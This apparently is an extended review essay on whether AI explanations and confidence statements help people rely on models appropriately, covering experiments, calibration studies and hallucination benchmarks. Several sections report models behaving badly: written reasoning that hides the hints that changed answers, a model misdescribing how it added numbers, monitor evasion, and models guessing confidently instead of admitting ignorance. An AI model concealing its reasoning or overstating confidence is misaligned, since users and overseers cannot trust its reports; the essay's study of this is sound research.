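The last apartment was made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure could have used it to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

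The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message moved further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a significant difference. Among those who didn't see the message, people shown the workings did worse than people who weren't, as before.

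This fits with information overload, but it is still a poor result for transparency. Seeing the model's workings did not help people correct its mistakes in any of the four experiments. The message did help, and a developer could produce a similar one by checking for unusual apartments, without explaining the model.

The researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the model's workings and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone with time and a reason to look for flaws can use a transparent model this way to predict failures in untested conditions, but people pricing one apartment after another apparently didn't.

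### Good arguments for wrong answers

Other experiments test explanations of individual answers rather than of the whole model. Many seemed to show that explanations help, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so people would have become more accurate just by following it more often.

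They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. About 100 people completed the task in each condition. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the AI's answer.

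People alone were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, they tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

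The book reviews were an exception. There, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone had found most of those reviews easy, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

For the law questions, the explanations were unrelated to how the AI reached its answers. One of the researchers condensed explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation book, then wrote an argument in the same style for each wrong answer. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants saw a carefully written argument for that answer. So this part of the experiment can't show how people would use a true account of a system's process, but it is better evidence of what happens when a wrong answer comes with a fluent argument, which is common with language models.

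Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the AI. In a sample of comments from people who had seen explanations, only about 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, and about 9% mentioned using them to read faster.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as the researchers had hoped, but their answers were no more accurate.

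### The average across 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured how well people and AI performed together, compared with either working alone. The figures are differences in performance, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

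| People with AI, compared with | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.25 | −0.21 |

AI help made people more accurate on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. This seems premature, because the table compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also puts every kind of explanation in one category, so useful and harmful explanations could cancel out. And it measures performance, which can stay the same when trust becomes better calibrated, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' census experiment.

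Who was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people alone did better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. On the bird task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. On the fake-review task, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%.

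Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, the second step of the argument for explanations, in which users judge whether the AI's process suits the case, is weakest where users most need help, because that judgment takes much of the same knowledge as handling the case. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. When an AI is much more accurate than its user, most attempts to overrule it will be mistakes.

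A system can also divide the work so that users don't have to judge its answers, but only three of the 106 experiments tried this. In one, an AI sorted an image itself when it was more confident than it predicted a person would be, and gave the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

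In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, judging whether an argument about a law question is sound is nearly as hard as answering the question. People who accept the AI's answer without checking it may be making a reasonable choice about where to put their effort.

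A simple inequality captures most of this argument. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and accepting a wrong answer costs the user L. If checking always reveals an error, it is worth at most pL to her. Let T be the cost of doing the task herself, and k the cost of checking the AI's answer with the help of an explanation. The explanation should change her behaviour only if

k < pL < T.

If the task is easy enough that T is less than pL, she will check the answer with or without an explanation. If the explanation is so hard to follow that k is more than pL, she won't check the answer either way.

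Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people. In most of them, participants said which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. The benefit disappeared when the researchers wrote out the path in words, such as "left, up, right", which made it much harder to check. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, participants never accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.

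In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong exits. If the AI is wrong one time in five, the larger bonus raises the value of a perfect check from 0.2 cents to 10 cents.

These explanations worked because people could use them to check the AI's answer, which is not the reason in the original argument. Anyone can check that a path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall. The path would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the path afterwards.

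Many decisions don't have a proof like this. A map of the pixels that influenced a skin-cancer system doesn't let a user check whether a lesion is melanoma. The researchers also made sure that every wrong path contained a visible error, whereas a real explanation of a wrong answer may look sound.

### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make users think harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and explained its suggested replacements by showing how much carbohydrate they saved and how similar they were in flavour.

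Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for them. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
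| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice, raising accuracy by about 19 points on the meals where the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. Since those made up three quarters of the total, the loss nearly cancelled the gain, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same gain would justify the loss if wrong advice were more common or did more harm.

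This is some evidence that people became better at telling good advice from bad, but not that explanations caused the improvement. Everyone who used the AI could see the same explanations, so the forcing designs might have worked equally well without them. The experiment also doesn't show that answering first is more effective than the other two designs, because the three didn't differ significantly.

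Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment offers some support for having people answer before they see the model. Its 1,000 participants first estimated the price of every apartment themselves. This time, people who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. Making their own estimates may have led participants to notice the odd layouts. It also gave them a different number to start from. In the first two experiments, participants had their guess at the model's price in front of them when they made their final estimate.

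Users may not welcome such designs. Buçinca and colleagues found that people did better when the advice was wrong in the conditions they liked and trusted less. The benefits also seemed larger for people who enjoy difficult thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and its best replacement right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% among everyone else. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone.

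### Explanations from language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In a study of 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that such explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent or the model gave sources. However, Warren, Eser and colleagues note in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) that checking sources didn't eliminate overreliance.

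Inconsistencies in an explanation are easy to check. If a model answers that most of a country's people live in its capital, then gives population figures showing that only a third do, a reader can reject the answer without knowing anything about the country. But a wrong explanation that is consistent gives her no such clue. Making explanations more coherent without making the answers more accurate could therefore worsen overreliance.

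Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Faithful reasoning would satisfy the first step of the argument.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the other cases, a user could have read all of the reasoning without learning that the hint had changed the answer.

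Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be unfaithful too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Hints may be an unusually hard test, because a model can use one without writing anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, because the model then has to write out some of the steps it uses. If so, written reasoning should be a better guide to how a model reached its answer after a long calculation than after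 a quick judgement. All these results come from models now well over a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Reasoning that isn't faithful can still help a user if she can check it as she would a proof. If a model lists the 20 amounts it added up from an invoice, a bookkeeper can compare them with the page and add them up herself to find out whether the total is right, whatever happened inside the model. But she can't use the list to predict how the model would do on an Arabic invoice, because for that she would need to know how it actually reads invoices.

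## Can a language model judge and state its own limits?

If the bookkeeper's program uses a language model, she can ask it about its limits. She might ask whether the total it just gave her is right, whether it could handle a batch of Arabic invoices, or which kinds of invoice it reads badly. These questions require the model, respectively, to judge one answer, predict its success on a task before trying it, and describe its general strengths and weaknesses. A model may be better at one of these than another, so researchers test them separately.

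### Judging one answer

Researchers test whether a model can judge its own answers by asking it for the probability that each answer is right, then comparing those probabilities with how often the answers are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answers an 88% chance of being right, but only 79% were.

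The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy depended a lot on difficulty. In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They then gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true probability was about 10%. Their confidence rose to 81% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92%.

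Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence falls too little as questions get harder. The average gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a harder test would produce a larger one. Users can't correct for it by subtracting nine points from the confidence stated for every answer, because that would make the models' confidence on easy questions even less accurate.

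Models that reason at length before answering were much better at judging their own accuracy on the lifespan test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better still. But life expectancy is unusually well documented, and the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

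Most users never ask for a probability, so they see only how sure the answer sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of phrases like "probably" and "I'm not entirely sure" to convert a model's wording into a number. They compared that number with other signs of confidence. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on a set of difficult factual questions. The last column gives the AUROC, the measure used earlier for ADeLe's predictions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

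| Sign of confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 48 points | 0.76 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 34 points | 0.81 |
| A stated number | 29 points | 0.81 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 26 points | 0.73 |

The ordinary wording separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, partly because the researchers counted refusals as zero confidence, but it made the answers sound far too certain. On an easier set of questions, the ordinary wording hardly separated right from wrong (0.54), while a stated confidence number still did (0.74). Models can therefore often, if asked, give more information about their uncertainty than users normally see.

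### Predicting success before starting

Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed before it answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate, before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks, the probability that they would solve it. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception, and improved from one version to the next.

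In this experiment, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning because a model that reasons first could solve the whole task before giving its prediction. The results may therefore understate what a model could predict if it had time to consider a task without solving it.

The researchers also offered models nine contracts in a row. Solving a contract's task earned $1, failing cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its results perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success on each contract expects to make 40 cents on each (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4), so it will accept them all.

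The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the problem lay in the estimates. GPT-4.1 was shown the results of its earlier contracts, but its predictions barely changed and its profits stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. They rose because the contracts it declined were more often ones it would have failed, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do.

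Models' predictions often didn't improve as they worked through a long task. The researchers asked ten models for a new estimate after each step of some software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

More recent models are still overconfident about what they can do. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points. The models also showed the hard-easy effect: they all lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

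A developer can correct a steady error of about 14 points by subtracting it, but that won't help if the model can't tell which tasks it will fail.

### Describing strengths and weaknesses

A model's general account of its own abilities seems to be even less reliable. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on estimating probabilities from data, and found that their ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were a comparatively unreliable predictor of how well they would do. Their performance also varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset, and expertise in the broader subject didn't explain the variation. So even an accurate statement like "I am good at medical questions" would leave out much of what a user needs to know.

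A model has no obvious source for an accurate description of its own limits. Most of its training text dates from before it existed, so the accounts of AI weaknesses in that text concern earlier systems. Developers can add their own test results to its training or instructions, but then the model is just repeating its system card, and users can trust the description only as far as they trust the card.

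Models can sometimes describe their own habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of behaviour such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour in words. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, or their code as insecure. But a habit that appears in every training example is probably much easier to describe than narrow weaknesses spread across thousands of subjects.

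### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) gives two reasons why models state falsehoods instead of admitting ignorance. The first lies in how models learn from text. A model can learn grammar from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. The researchers show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only to imitate that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

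The other reason is that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |
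| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, the model that always guesses scores higher, despite getting 36 answers wrong. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests, or picks the version with the highest score, will end up with a model that guesses.

In general, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)k on average. This is positive when

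p > k/(1 + k).

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, zero for not answering, and deducts k points for an error. If k is zero, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. If k is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if k is 9, only when it is more than 90% likely. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that models score best by answering only when their chance of being right is above t.

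OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model first, though it made almost three times as many errors.

Some tests have since changed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an index of model intelligence. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 5% of the index now depends on how well models avoid wrong answers to questions they can't get right. But accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%, and another test in the index, HLE-Diamond, gives credit only for right answers. A developer who wants a higher score therefore still has some reason to encourage guessing.

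### How often do current models guess?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test behind that 5%. It asks difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models can't look anything up, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

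incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The benchmark measures how many questions a model answers wrongly, as a share of those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. The current version has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't comparable with those from 2025.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, using scores from the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm also reports a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The figures marked "about" come from combining these scores.

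| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | About 65–79% | About 12–21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | About 57% | 79% | About 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 58% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 48% | About 2% |

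Companies use different names for their effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Argon's top setting at release was "high", according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). More effort doesn't necessarily mean less guessing, since Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort.

These rates leave out every question the model got right, so Astra's 59% is not the share of its answers that were wrong. Fable has a higher rate than Opus, but its answers are less likely to be wrong (about 13%, compared with 21%) because it answers more of the questions correctly. The questions also require expert knowledge, so errors should be rarer in everyday use, especially when a model can search the web.

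The measure also does not account for how sure a model sounds. "I think it was 1987, but I'm not certain" presumably counts as an error if the year was 1986, just as a confident claim would. Lucky guesses count as correct answers.

A model's hallucination rate depends on both how well it knows its limits and how much risk it will take, so a high rate doesn't prove that it misjudges what it knows. Suppose a model has exactly a 60% chance of getting each question right, knows this, and always answers. It will get 40% of the questions wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate will be 100%. Yet it judges its own answers perfectly, and answering every question gives it the highest expected net score.

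Companies can use the term "hallucination rate" for very different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra dropped from 4.2% to 2% on launch day in September 2026. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 50% for the same model.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document describing how they should behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence and reasoning. Anthropic also compares Claude to a good professional, who knows the limits of their expertise and is honest about how confident they are, what they did and didn't do, and any mistakes they made.

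OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions ask models to mention uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does. A model should say which part of its answer is doubtful, instead of adding a bland remark about being an AI. The original version, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
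4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

By this standard, most tests reward the wrong thing, because they treat the last three outcomes as equally bad.

The evidence suggests that models often don't follow these rules. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were explicitly told to answer only when confident, but on at least half of the questions they didn't get right, they gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Tao and colleagues found that most models they tested, including GPT-5, expressed uncertainty poorly in their ordinary wording. In Anthropic's experiments with hidden hints, models' written reasoning also often failed to mention what had changed their answers.

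It is harder to say how far short current models fall, because neither document sets a numerical target and the guessing test doesn't distinguish hedged wrong answers from confident ones, which the Model Spec treats as worse. In a better test, researchers would ask questions the way ordinary users do, without telling the model to hold back, and record how confident each wrong answer sounds.

Developers seem able to reduce guessing when they try. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. But the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a year after the company published an analysis of why models guess.

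### Training models to state their confidence accurately

Training can make a model overconfident even if the tests are well designed. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Michael and colleagues point out that if people prefer answers that sound sure, this training may teach the model to overstate its confidence.

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give a probability q along with each answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

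y − (q − y)².

The second term is the Brier score described earlier. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a reward for correctness alone, it would earn 0.60 on average whatever confidence it stated.

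Damani and colleagues found that this reward made models' confidence much better calibrated without reducing their accuracy, including on kinds of questions the models hadn't been trained on. Ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

Other methods adjust the model's wording. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on suitably hedged answers, and it became better at matching its wording to its accuracy and at separating right answers from wrong ones.

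Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, edit a model's answers without changing the model. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the estimate using the model's record on earlier questions, and looks up phrases that express the corrected level. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. If answers that sound 90% sure have been right only 65% of the time, "It is almost certainly Lima" might become "It is probably Lima". The method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction.

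The correction applies the same formula to every answer, so, like the adjustments to weather forecasts, it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

A more serious worry is that these methods, like other confidence signals, could fail in conditions unlike those in training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions worked well on familiar kinds of task and partly carried over to new ones, but were poorly calibrated there.

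### The cost of too much caution

A developer could reduce a model's hallucination rate to zero by having it refuse every question, so a low rate isn't enough to make a model useful. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 50 questions right, a 60% chance on another 30 and a 10% chance on the remaining 20.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 67.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
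| Answer only if more than 50% sure | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 |
| Answer only if more than 90% sure | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

A model that declines the hardest 20 questions avoids 18 errors and loses only two right answers. Declining the next 30 as well avoids 12 more errors but loses 18 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

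The same trade-off applies to real models. On 100 of Artificial Analysis's questions, Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 58 right and 5 wrong. Fable therefore gives about 21 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, so it is better for a user unless a wrong answer harms her more than about three times as much as a right one helps her. Carbon would suit someone checking drug doses, and Fable would suit someone collecting ideas that she will look up anyway.

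A model can answer the 30 middling questions and say that it is about 60% sure, instead of declining them. The user then gets the 18 right answers and can decide which answers to check. But this works only if the model hedges selectively. If it adds "I may be wrong" to all 100 answers, the remark is no more help than a general warning in deciding which to check. Anthropic's constitution warns against needless caveats as well as overconfidence.

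## How do people read a language model's statements of confidence?

An accurate statement of confidence helps only if people read it correctly and can act on it. Most readers judge a chatbot's confidence from its wording, and features unrelated to accuracy, such as an answer's length and tone, can easily sway them.

### What readers miss in an ordinary answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that language models assign internally to their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' text. In the two main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects like physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia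 questions.

In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. To simulate a model that describes its confidence accurately, they kept only the estimates from cases where the wording matched the internal confidence. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

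| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: model's internal confidence | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Gap: readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Gap: readers, matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Separation: model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Separation: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
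| Separation: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. Matching the wording to these probabilities closed between a third and two thirds of that gap. The researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which probably exaggerates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, the average result over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations.

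Steyvers and colleagues also conclude that people consistently overestimate the models, but part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. They spread the questions evenly over the range of internal confidence, which meant many were hard. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have been 22 percentage points too confident. The choice of questions can't explain the overestimate for PaLM 2, which did about as well on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

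Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest were statements of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The separation between right and wrong answers in people's confidence was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on people's ratings encourages overconfident explanations, because people prefer long, detailed answers.

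Matching the wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Like the people in Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, they could better judge when to doubt the model but couldn't improve on its answers.

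### Hedges as a prompt to check

People may do better if they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search tool, which was right on half the questions. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

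| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Used their own web search | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 93% | 74% |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 19% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 23% | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 75% | 27% | 73% |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by nine points, even though the hedges were random and gave no clue about whether an answer was right. They probably worked by making people check the answers. Nearly all the participants without AI answers searched the web, and they did best, so anything that prompted people to search was likely to help. Random hedges would be much less useful with an AI that was right 95% of the time, because most of the extra checking would find nothing wrong.

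The evidence is mixed for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the two hedging groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 14 points and a first-person hedge by only six. First-person hedges may instead have made people more careful with every answer, since people who saw them did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers. These hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with willingness averaging 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges and 3.4 with impersonal ones.

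Badly placed hedges may do harm when people can't check what the AI did. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged recorded moves from a puzzle game. In the game, a player describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and an AI chooses one and reports back, but the player can't see which piece it chose. With the AI's usual reports, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones.

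The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each report, and hedges to moves they knew were wrong. Participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But a real system can't reliably identify its wrong moves. When the researchers placed the hedges using the model's uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at picking out errors, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

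### What does "85% confident" mean?

People also disagree about what a confidence score measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people who regularly use AI chatbots and found at least four interpretations:

- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

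Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. The interpretation matters because it affects whether a user checks the answer. If 85% is the probability that a drug dose is right, she should look the dose up, but she may see no need to if she thinks 85% means the AI has already verified it.

People also interpret hedges in different ways. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the AI could not answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or make the AI seem more human, so they would have little reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

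Words like "probably" also cause confusion, because models and people use them differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used earlier psychological studies to build a table of the probabilities people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Toss-up" came out at 50% and "definite" at 99%. They then used the table to convert two models' wording into numbers. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance on seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance on the eighth, GPT-4o's answers to school maths problems.

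The researchers also worked out what each phrase should mean for a particular model, based on how often its answers containing that phrase were right. If people read "possible" as 40%, but a model's answers containing the word are right 75% of the time, readers will doubt those answers too much. Duan and colleagues found that models often use words like "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do.

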